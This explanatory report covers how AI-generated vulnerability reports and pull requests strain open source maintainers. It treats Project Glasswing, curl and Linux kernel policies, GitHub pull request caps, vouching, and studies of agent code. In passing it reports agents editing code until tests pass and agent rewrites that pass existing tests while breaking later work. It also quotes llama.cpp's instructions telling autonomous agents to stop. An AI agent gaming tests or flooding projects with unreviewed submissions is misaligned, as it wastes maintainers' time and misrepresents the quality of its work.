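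Delays in reviewing security advisories matter to users because tools rely on reviewed advisories to warn developers about vulnerable dependencies. Only about 8% of the 288,604 advisories published from 2019 to 2025 completed a review, according to Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others*. When a review takes weeks, an online shop may keep running a vulnerable version of a package after the maintainer has released a fix, because the shop's developer hasn't received an alert.

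### Duplicate reports to the Linux kernel

People who run similar models on the same code tend to find the same flaws. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of AI-assisted reports. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), he wrote that anyone who finds a bug with AI should assume somebody else has found it too, and should add a patch and some understanding of their own.

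The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as public. In the security team's experience, several researchers report such a bug at once, often on the same day. Attackers can probably find these bugs with the same widely available tools, so secrecy protects users less than it used to. It also prevents researchers who are about to report a bug from seeing that someone else already has.

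Reporters must still keep the reproducer private and give it to maintainers on request. They also have to list the affected versions, describe the problem and state the conditions that trigger it. They should test the reproducer and propose a tested fix, which moves some of the work back to the person whose tools made the report easy to produce. Reports should be short and in plain text, since AI-written ones tend to bury the important details. Maintainers may ignore reports that don't follow these rules.

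Most of the bugs reported to the kernel's security team turn out to be ordinary ones. The team also says that AI-assisted reports are sometimes so poor or inaccurate that maintainers have to ignore them, so at least one project still has the problem with low-quality AI reports that curl has escaped.

Curl and the Linux kernel both now handle some vulnerability reports in public. Curl decides which ones by severity, keeping the most dangerous flaws private, while the kernel decides by how the reporter found the bug, on the theory that a flaw found with AI is no longer secret. The kernel's rule is easier to apply because reporters are poor judges of severity. However, it gives less protection when only one person has found a serious flaw, and it depends on reporters admitting that they used AI.

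### What Project Glasswing sent to maintainers

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme to find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers do. It began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations because the model was so capable at hacking. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open source projects itself. It passes many of the findings to outside security firms, which reproduce them and write reports for the maintainers. It sends other findings straight to maintainers without that check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

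The first row of the table below combines both routes. The May figures come from the programme's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come directly from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
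| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic's total grew by about 149 reports a week, while maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports came. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because maintainers will reject some reports and have had little time to fix some recent ones. Anthropic may also miss patches that projects release without an advisory. However, the number of new reports is an underestimate, because Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from its November totals (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

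The models have produced 37,966 candidate findings, but the firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them by November. They judged 6,009 of those to be real and had reported 1,862. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs haven't reached maintainers because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), identifies fixing bugs as the bottleneck. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 reported by then had patches. The average probably covers only patched bugs, in which case it will rise as maintainers finish the slower ones.

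Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust its figures without details. Anthropic answered that publishing details early would put users at risk. The convention is to wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Since Schneier's article, the dashboard has begun to list individual findings once their waiting period ends, so outsiders can check more of them.

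Another dispute is over how many findings matter. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but their count includes duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. VulnCheck asks whether attackers can reach the code in question, and whether each finding is a vulnerability or just a bug. Curl's experience gives some support to both sides. Its first scan with Mythos, in May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as a plain bug and three as false alarms. The same scan also found about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms.

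In November, Anthropic's newer OSS Scanner service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, after a maintainer had signed the project up. The team accepted five, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. So 91% of the findings were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standard, which the project had recently raised. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. OpenAI's models gave a similar result in June, when an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits worked with OpenAI to examine curl's code for a week. The work produced 22 issues, and the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability by the time of *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, June 2026). Curl is unusually well tested, so scans of neglected code may find a higher share of serious flaws.

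### Help with fixing

Some of these programmes also send patches. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic promises to suggest fixes where possible and to keep to a pace that maintainers can handle. Several of the 45 findings sent to curl came with a patch. A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. A partial patch still helps because it shows what the reporter thinks is wrong.

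Companies also help maintainers by filtering bug reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open source security project, to help maintainers sort through bug reports. Good filtering saves maintainers from assessing false alarms, but they still have to deal with the real flaws.

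Open source projects need people to fix the vulnerabilities that agents find. Mozilla, which employs developers to work on Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version while testing Anthropic's Mythos. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they didn't have to work through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. In May, Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers. No new customers signed up during the July pause, when curl handled vulnerabilities only for companies with a contract.

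### When finding flaws makes software safer

There is a strong case for searching for flaws, because they already exist and attackers can use similar tools. In September a researcher at Anthropic using OSS Scanner found one of curl's most serious flaws in years. The maintainers confirmed it within hours, cut two weeks from their release schedule and shipped a fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. Users are better off because a friendly researcher reported it. Almost all of curl's recent vulnerabilities were of low or medium severity, which suggests that very dangerous flaws are rare in well-maintained code.

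That benefit depends on maintainers having time for the important reports. A team busy with dozens of harmless oddities may be slower to notice a dangerous flaw. Each CVE also creates work for security teams, who have to check their systems and install updates, so Stenberg refuses to issue one for problems that no real user is likely to meet. It isn't clear whether reports will slow as maintainers fix the existing flaws. In April he mentioned a suggestion that findings might level off within a few years, as they did with earlier automated testing tools, but projects keep adding new code with new mistakes.

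A fix can also increase the danger for people who don't install it, because attackers can see from the changed code where the flaw was. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that agents can turn these clues into working attacks, which leaves less time to update (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Some projects add to the danger by fixing a flaw in their main code but not in other versions that people still use. Bressers (2026) explains in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that these omissions used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find. Both attackers and defenders can search for them.

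Even a released fix can fail to reach the software that needs it. Staff at a large US power infrastructure company found an old copy of curl's library on a Windows machine and asked the maintainers to update it. They couldn't, because thousands of Windows applications include their own copies of the library, and only the maker of the application that had installed this one could safely replace it. The company first had to find out which application that was.

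## How projects and platforms limit outside contributions

An open source licence doesn't require maintainers to read pull requests. A project that receives too many bad ones can limit how many each person sends, who may send them or what they may contain. It can ask contributors to explain their changes or say whether they used AI. It can also stop accepting outside code.

### Caps on open pull requests

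In June 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting maintainers cap the number of pull requests that each person without write access (permission to change the repository directly) can have open at once. Someone who reaches the cap has to close a pull request, or wait for a maintainer to deal with one, before opening another. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors through a bypass list. Pull requests opened by a person's AI agent count towards that person's cap, but drafts don't, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Since August, organisations have been able to set one cap for all their repositories (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

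A contributor with a cap of three has to choose what to submit. Running the cap takes maintainers almost no time. GitHub's announcement quotes maintainers of three projects who like the cap, including one at AutoGPT who said it had made the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub gives no figures on the cap's effect.

The cap applies to open pull requests, so its effect on the number submitted depends on how long each one stays open. If L is the cap and T is the average time a pull request stays open, in weeks, then

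submissions per person per week ≤ L / T.

If a project limits each contributor to three open pull requests and takes six weeks to review them, even an excellent contributor can send only one every two weeks on average. If maintainers close bad pull requests within a day, a careless contributor can send 21 a week. A cap therefore works poorly alongside fast rejection unless maintainers also ban repeat offenders.

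The cap also does little about a crowd of people who send one pull request each. Most contributors in Raskin and colleagues' study of slop had only one flagged pull request. The cap doesn't stop someone from sending one to each of several hundred projects either, but GitHub is exploring controls that work across repositories. It also plans to let people exceed the cap automatically if they have an older account, belong to the organisation or have already had a pull request merged there.

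### Vouching and account history

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, built Vouch, which uses a list of names to decide who can contribute to a project (Willison, 2026). The list is a text file that marks people as vouched for or denounced. When someone opens a pull request, a script checks the list and can automatically close the request if nobody has vouched for them. People with write access add names by commenting on an issue or discussion. A project can also choose a weaker setting that blocks only people it has denounced.

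Ghostty uses the strict version. A first-time contributor needs a maintainer's vouch before opening a pull request but can then submit more without asking again (Robles and German, 2026, *Open Source Stewardship Communities*). The project allows AI under conditions quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026). Contributors must name the tool, say how much of the work it did, and be able to explain the change without its help. A person must also review and edit any AI-written text in issues and discussions. Ghostty puts people who submit slop on a public list that blocks them from contributing again. Other projects can also use the list.

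With vouching, maintainers make one decision about each newcomer instead of one about every pull request. Someone still has to read the requests to be vouched for, and an agent can write a convincing one. A vouched contributor can also start sending slop later. Projects can import each other's lists, which saves work, but one maintainer's unfair denouncement could then shut a person out of several projects. Robles and German say that because people tend to know others like themselves, admission by endorsement may produce a narrower group of contributors. This is plausible, but they have no data on it. Hashimoto's project describes the system as experimental.

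A contributor's history is an easier signal to check. Since April 2026, GitHub has shown contributors' roles in a project's list of pull requests, so maintainers can see them before reading a pull request (GitHub, 2026). *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for using such signals. It compared 22,953 pull requests from 1,719 people who used coding agents. Pull requests from the less experienced group received 4.52 times as many review comments, stayed open 5.16 times as long and had a 31% lower acceptance rate.

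These are group averages, so a filter based on experience would also block good changes from beginners. Account age is a particularly weak test because an account gets older even if its owner does nothing.

### Tests, size limits and questions about the change

Filters that judge contributions by their content apply the same standard to everyone. Automated tests can reject broken code before a maintainer sees it, but an agent can run the same tests and keep editing until they pass. Size limits catch large rewrites but miss most low-quality AI-generated contributions, which tend to be small.

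Some projects ask contributors for a proposal before they submit code. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, requires contributors to get significant changes approved in an issue first. Its maintainers had received thousand-line pull requests, obviously written by AI, for features nobody had requested. Maintainers can reject an unwanted feature much faster by reading a short proposal than by reviewing the finished code.

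Other rules test whether a person is paying attention. Maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label suspicious submissions "maybe automated", and the project closes them after three days unless a real person responds. Responding takes a genuine contributor about a minute. A more demanding version requires contributors to explain why the change is needed and which alternatives they considered. Afroz and colleagues compare this to the small challenges that websites give visitors during a denial-of-service attack. They argue that an understanding of the project is harder to fake over several rounds of discussion than code is, but they leave open how quickly agents will learn to fake it.

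Some contributors already pass a reviewer's questions straight to an agent. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database query engine Apache DataFusion, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that he often gets what look like unedited AI replies within minutes of commenting. He says he learns little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors do either. When contributors do this, asking them for an explanation takes more of the maintainer's time than of theirs.

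### Disclosure rules and two opposite policies

Written AI policies are very recent. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found 92 files devoted to AI policy among the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026. A search that also covered general contribution guidelines found policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories. The researchers added 36 policies from well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

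| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Bans AI in code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor responsible | 43.4% |
| Bans AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% |

In the earlier study by Hora and Robbes, 78% of 118 policies allowed AI. The increase to 83.3% may not mean that projects have relaxed their rules, because the second sample is larger and includes different kinds of projects and files.

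When contributors disclose AI use, reviewers know to look more carefully, and there is a record in case the AI copied someone else's code. Disclosing takes an honest contributor one sentence. But a disclosure rule relies on the people it is meant to catch to report themselves, and few of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' study had disclosed AI use at the start. Contributors have a reason to hide it if they expect maintainers to reject AI-assisted work. The maintainers of Deno, a program for running JavaScript, try to remove that reason by promising not to penalize AI use. They also reject pull requests they suspect of hiding it, though their suspicions can be wrong.

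Projects also have conflicting rules about crediting AI. The data-streaming project Apache Kafka asks for a line in the commit message crediting the AI, and accepts the co-author line that many agents add by default. RustPython forbids that line and requires a different one, while the Python library Requests tells contributors to remove all AI co-author tags. An agent that handles credit the same way everywhere will break some project's rules.

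The Zig programming language project bans all AI-generated content, in both code and prose. Webpack, a tool that packages JavaScript for websites, accepts AI help with code, issues, security reports and comments, but only if a human stays involved. The project says it requires this because contributions create work for it. It also asks newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand, and tells them that passing a maintainer's feedback to an AI doesn't help anyone grow.

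Zig's ban on AI contributions lets maintainers reject obvious AI output without judging its quality or discussing it. But the ban also excludes good AI-assisted changes, and it probably deters honest people more than dishonest ones, because maintainers can't reliably recognise AI-assisted changes that were made carefully. Webpack can accept good AI-assisted changes, but its reviewers have to find out whether each contributor understands the code, which may take several exchanges. A ban makes more sense for a project that already has plenty of skilled contributors and very little time for reviewing.

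Most policies leave enforcement to maintainers. Of the 188 measures against slop that Hora and colleagues counted in the policies, 91 were closing pull requests with little or no review, 39 were banning or blocking people, 26 were bans on fully autonomous agents, and only three were caps. Some projects also address agents directly. For example, the instructions in llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, tell autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Such instructions take little effort to add, but they work only if the agent reads and follows them.

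### Closing pull requests to outsiders

On 13 February 2026, GitHub introduced two stricter settings (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). A project can disable pull requests entirely, which also hides existing ones. Or it can let only people with write access open them, while everyone else can still read and comment. In June, GitHub (2026) added a similar restriction for issues.

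Some projects refuse all outside pull requests. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) gives two examples from September 2026: tldraw, a toolkit for building online whiteboards, and Flue, a framework for building agents. Flue automatically closes outside pull requests, turning proposed fixes into issues and feature requests into discussions. The new web browser Ladybird no longer accepts public pull requests but still welcomes bug reports and testing. OpenAI accepts code for its Codex agent by invitation only.

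Blocking pull requests from outsiders keeps out all their bad ones, but they can still submit bad issues. PocketBase, a small database server, temporarily restricted pull requests to existing collaborators because of AI spam. It asked everyone else to open an issue or discussion with a link to their own copy of the code, so maintainers who follow the link still have to read outsiders' code.

Robles and German note that several of these projects' maintainers use agents themselves and can often make a change faster than they can review a stranger's version. Users with unusual needs are among those who lose out. They could once improve the odds of getting a feature by writing it, but now they depend on the maintainers' priorities or have to maintain a fork.

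Limiting outside contributions also makes maintainers harder to replace, because people have traditionally become maintainers by contributing code and having it reviewed. A single maintainer with good agents can keep a project looking healthy for years without training anyone to take over. Robles and German compare these projects to land trusts, which hold land for a community and deliberately prepare future stewards. They don't recommend reopening pull requests to everyone, because that would bring back the reviewing work that led projects to close them.

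### What people in open source say they would adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers and identified 11 ways to respond to AI-generated contributions. They then surveyed 229 people involved in open source about how likely they were to adopt each one. The researchers rated how much effort each one takes based on the interviewees' descriptions.

| Response | Effort | Likely or very likely to adopt |
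|---|---|---|
| Tighten automated checks | Low | 73% |
| Close red-flagged submissions without review | Low | 71% |
| Check that contributors understand their changes | Medium | 67% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Ask about intent or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fit the AI policy to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
| Flag risky submissions, for example by account age or size | Medium | 58% |
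| Use AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judge the contributor's plan before, or instead of, the code | High | 43% |
| Rely on verified identity or endorsement | High | 39% |
| Share out the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

Every response that takes low or medium effort has majority support, but none of the high-effort ones do. Reviewers who are already overloaded can't easily adopt a new system, even one that would reduce their workload. Endorsement may therefore have low support more because of the work involved than because people object to judging contributors by identity.

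The survey measured what people would do, so it provides no evidence about what works. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and by email, so people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The list also left out caps on contributions and complete closure to outsiders.

### How Apache DataFusion handled its backlog

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of these contributors mean well, since someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open source projects may not realize how that affects maintainers.

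The maintainers combined several of the measures above:

- They limited people without write access to three open pull requests each, not counting drafts.
- They told autonomous agents not to submit anything without meaningful human oversight, and closed such submissions sooner.
- They used a script to label prolific authors who seemed to put little effort into each pull request, and closed their work if they ignored comments or sent back unedited AI replies.
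- They moved automated tests to contributors' own copies of the repository, which uses the contributors' computing allowance on GitHub.

The last change has the clearest measured effect. The wait for tests to start, which had exceeded seven hours on the worst days, fell to minutes. Contributors now bear a small part of the cost of their submissions.

Lamb also asks for changes far more often, even on pull requests that someone else has approved, because some maintainers seem to approve whatever an AI reviewer has approved. One pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 by the time the project merged it. In another, the author had to reread the AI's long comments and personally reword them, which cut the added lines from 1,526 to 1,164. Lamb presents both as successes, and they took a skilled reviewer several rounds of review.

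The number of open pull requests was still rising on 1 December. It might have risen faster without the changes, but there is no comparison project to test this against. The cap alone couldn't have stopped the growth, because the number of new contributors was rising quickly and 167 people with three open pull requests each are enough to keep 500 open.

### Whether the limits shut out newcomers

The main objection to filtering contributions by sender is that it shuts out honest beginners, who have no track record and know nobody who could vouch for them. Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap", in which projects protect their current reviewers by cutting off the people who would have replaced them. The damage takes years to show because that is how long contributors need to become maintainers.

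Lamb replies that open access was already failing people. He used to put newcomers first, but they sent so many pull requests that established contributors often waited weeks for his reviews. He blames some of the delay on his own habit of starting too many things. He now gives priority to people who actually use the software, previous contributors, pull requests that others have approved, and people whose accounts are more than a year old. He admits that this makes it harder for beginners to make the first contribution that would earn them priority, but he is confident that motivated ones will find a way.

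Both sides could be right, depending on how many honest newcomers a filter lets through. Suppose maintainers can review K pull requests a week, N arrive, and they choose which to review at random. A newcomer's chance of a review that week is K / N. Now suppose a filter removes enough submissions for maintainers to review all the rest, and lets through a share h of the honest newcomers. More of them get a review if

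h > K / N.

In the earlier example, maintainers could review 40 of 120 weekly submissions, so K / N is one third. A filter that admits half of the honest newcomers would help them as a group, but one that admits a fifth would hurt them. Complete closure always hurts them, because h is zero. If maintainers already review strangers last, a newcomer's chance under open access is below K / N, and even a fairly strict filter could improve it.

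No study has measured how these restrictions affect legitimate contributors, and Hora and colleagues say the effect is unclear. DataFusion's cap was in place by October 19, and its published count of first-time authors ends that month, so there is too little data after the change to compare.

There is some evidence that newcomers were already getting less help. Organisers of unitaryHACK, a community event for quantum software, report that unverified AI submissions take maintainers' time away from mentoring, according to *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026). Projects can protect some of that time without excluding anyone. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) found that AI policies also aim to preserve ways for newcomers to learn. Two of the policy changes that Hora and colleagues tracked banned AI on easy issues that come with instructions, which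 beginners can still take if they work without an agent.

Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) examined 406,826 issues in 37 popular repositories from July 2021 to June 2025 in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*. The share labelled as good first issues, which are tasks meant for newcomers, was stable until January 2024 and then fell significantly, with large differences between projects. The decline began two years before GitHub introduced its new settings, so they can't have caused it. It also began well before the surge in agents' pull requests.

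## Projects that use agents themselves: output, upkeep and human contributors

Some maintainers who restrict outside pull requests run their own agents. They choose the tasks, know the code, and can discard a bad result without explaining why to an outside contributor. The open questions are whether their projects produce more, whether the code gets harder to maintain, and whether people keep contributing.

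By mid-October 2025, 15–19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026). In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida (2026) examined 25,264 agent pull requests in 2,361 popular repositories and found that projects with five contributors or fewer had the most agent activity per project. The median project had only one or two agent pull requests in three months of 2025, as LeadDev reported from the same analysis, and in 79% of cases the same developer both reviewed and modified the agent's work. A project counted as adopting an agent may therefore be one where a single developer tried it.

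*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects, many of which consist almost entirely of agents' work. Before-and-after studies can't include such projects, because they have no period before agent adoption.

### Early gains in output and lasting complexity

Several of the studies below use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted an agent with the change over the same period in similar projects that didn't. If both groups would have changed by the same amount had neither adopted an agent, the difference between the two changes is the effect of adoption.

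*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used this method to test whether agents add anything for developers who already have an AI editor, which suggests code as they type. It dates adoption from a project's first agent pull request and includes only projects with at least ten such pull requests. The researchers split the adopters into 401 repositories with no sign of an AI editor and 117 that had used one before. They matched the first group with 606 similar repositories that hadn't adopted agents, and the second with 73.

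| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of lines that are comments | +4% (not significant) | +22% |

Static-analysis warnings report possible problems that a program finds by reading code without running it. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow. It goes up when conditions and loops are nested inside one another.

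Projects new to AI had the largest gains at the start. In the month they adopted an agent, commits more than doubled and lines added more than tripled. Lines added then stayed roughly 50–110% above the expected level for six months. Projects that had already used an AI editor had 16–28% more commits for about three months, then the estimates fell to zero and below. Code complexity stayed high in both groups.

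Part of the jump in the first month follows from the definition, since someone must have been working on the project for an agent pull request to exist. The two groups also differ in size. The median project with an earlier AI editor had 423 stars and 740 pull requests, compared with 68 and 122 in the other group. Agents may have added less in the earlier-editor group because bigger projects take longer to review and integrate changes, as Agarwal and colleagues also suggest. Complexity in that group was already significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the difference.

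*Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller rise. The study covered 603 projects that had added a configuration file for an agent, and it measured complexity per function. Cognitive complexity rose by about 11% in Python code, and a simpler measure, which counts the possible paths through a function, rose by 3–4% across all languages. A per-function score doesn't go up just because a project has more functions, but this may not explain the whole gap, since Agarwal and colleagues also adjusted for the amount of code. Adoption probably makes code more complex, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure.

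Commits and lines of code are also weak measures of what users get. A project can add 77% more lines without fixing more bugs, and neither study measured bug fixes.

### Whether agents' code makes the next change harder

A higher complexity score matters to a maintainer only if the code is harder to work on later. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agent-written code makes later work harder, using 1,377 tasks from four collections of real programming problems. For each task, they deleted the contents of the relevant functions and had an agent write them again. They kept the new version only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour and didn't already solve the task. Then they gave an agent the original task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's version.

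Agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agents' code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task collection. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% of tasks solved, on a collection with long edits across several files. On average across the four models, the success rate fell by 8.2 percentage points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and by 4.1 points for bug fixes. The largest gain, 6.2 points for one model, came from only 16 tasks.

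In 64% of the 454 cases where the agent succeeded from only one starting point, that starting point was the human code. The complexity of the agent's first version didn't predict which starting point would lead to success, which is a reason to be careful with the complexity figures above. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks its input or handles errors. Suppose the date package's original code stops with an error when it receives 31 February, while an agent's version returns an empty value. Both can pass the existing tests, but a later change that relies on the error will fail on the agent's version.

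*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three changes, built from the histories of 50 Python repositories. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from its own. Across five coding systems, two models and 1,996 pairs of attempts, the share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own work. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all the tests for earlier changes also had to pass.

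Nearly all of this disadvantage came from mistakes the agents had already made. Two thirds of the repositories that agents inherited from their own earlier work already failed some earlier tests, and only 1.9% of the attempts that started from those repositories ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all its tests and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to 6.1).

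Patel and colleagues also started from code that passed its tests, yet found a gap. Their tasks often came from large codebases, whereas the median repository in Pan and colleagues' study had only 1,744 lines of Python, so the agents in Patel and colleagues' study may have had more existing behaviour to disturb without failing a test. Both results suggest that maintainers who use agents should put effort into tests. This can be hard, as Pan and colleagues had to write new tests for 108 of the 300 changes in their sequences because the developers' own commits had none that could detect the change.

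Real maintainers would also have rejected some of the broken code before an agent could build on it. But in both studies an agent did the follow-up work, so they don't measure how hard it is for a person to build on agents' code. Patel and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5, which is older than the models many maintainers now use.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a larger comparison, in which agents will redo fixes that people made before 2021 in mature open source projects. The researchers will compare the two versions on measures such as complexity, duplication and rule violations, and follow the differences across releases. They expect the agents' code to be worse but have no results yet.

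### What happens to agents' code after merging

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) found that files created by agents received fewer changes than files created by people, which suggests that the agents' code was not full of faults. It compared 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular repositories with 508 that people had created in the same projects over the same period. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits after creation, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to people's.

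Developers may leave a file unchanged because it works, because nobody uses it, or because they don't understand it well enough to change it. Sawada and colleagues raise all three possibilities but can't distinguish between them.

They also found that people made 83% of the later commits to agents' files. This figure probably overstates the work people did by hand, because the researchers recognised agents only by account name and would have missed any agent working under a developer's account.

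Other researchers have measured how long individual lines survive before someone changes them, with conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much the result depends on the method by running 88 versions of the analysis on 854,139 lines in 215 repositories. They varied choices such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

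Their results for Devin, which works more independently, depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that Devin's code changed sooner than people's. But one commit often changes many lines in the same repository. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within the same repository showed no difference.

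Xia and Miller found that agents' lines were changed about as often as people's but needed corrective changes at a 49% higher rate. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the second finding depended on how they separated corrections from other changes, which casts doubt on it. The evidence so far doesn't show that maintainers have to rewrite agents' code unusually soon. It covers only code that passed review, mostly from 2025, so it can't show much about problems that take years to appear.

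### A smaller share for newcomers, with no fall in headcount

*Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, Jiang and Koziolek, 2026) is the largest study of how adopting an agent affects the people in a project. It used difference-in-differences on 11,097 GitHub repositories from January 2023 to May 2026. Adoption did not significantly change the number of human contributors, but newcomers' share of participation fell by 3.7 percentage points immediately afterward and stayed down. Review depth rose by 5.3%, which the researchers interpret as work moving from writing code to reviewing it.

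A share can fall without anyone leaving. Suppose newcomers open 20 of a project's 100 pull requests each month, and agents then add 23 more. Newcomers still open 20, but their share is now

20 / 123 = 16.3%,

which is 3.7 points lower. Zhang and colleagues call this dilution. If newcomers had left instead, we would expect the number of human contributors to fall as well, unless more regular contributors had happened to replace them.

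Xu and colleagues counted newcomers directly, which helps to rule out that exception. In their 603 projects, the number of newcomers didn't fall significantly after adoption, and newcomers were as likely to stay as before. Projects labelled no fewer tasks as good first issues, though the data on this were sparse. Participation held up even in groups of projects where complexity had risen. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because one measured newcomers' share and the other their number.

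For the supply of future maintainers, the number matters more directly:

new maintainers = newcomers × share who stay × share of those who later become maintainers.

The studies suggest that the first two terms haven't changed much in established projects. Neither provides much evidence about the third, because most of these projects adopted agents too recently for their newcomers to have become maintainers. A smaller share could still be harmful if reviewers have less time for each newcomer. Deeper reviews help newcomers learn only if the extra effort goes into their pull requests rather than into checking agents' work. A steady headcount also includes people who now contribute mainly by prompting an agent, and they may be learning less about the code than earlier newcomers did.

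Projects can use AI for reviewing as well as writing. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects that adopted Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub launched in February 2025 to comment on pull requests before a person decides. Maintainers could merge people's pull requests faster, but they also received many more at first, and their reviewing workload grew. People later sent fewer pull requests, while bots continued to send more, and the bots' pull requests took longer to merge. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, and only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents. Those 13 opened 1.7% of all the pull requests, so the slower merging is weak evidence about coding agents. The increase in submissions is more useful because it suggests that faster reviews can attract enough extra work to cancel the time they save.

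### How Vercel reduced the AI SDK's backlog

The AI SDK, the hosting company Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, has more than 20 million npm downloads a week. It was receiving over 100 new issues a month, and by late June 2026 it had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes the team of agents that Vercel built in response.

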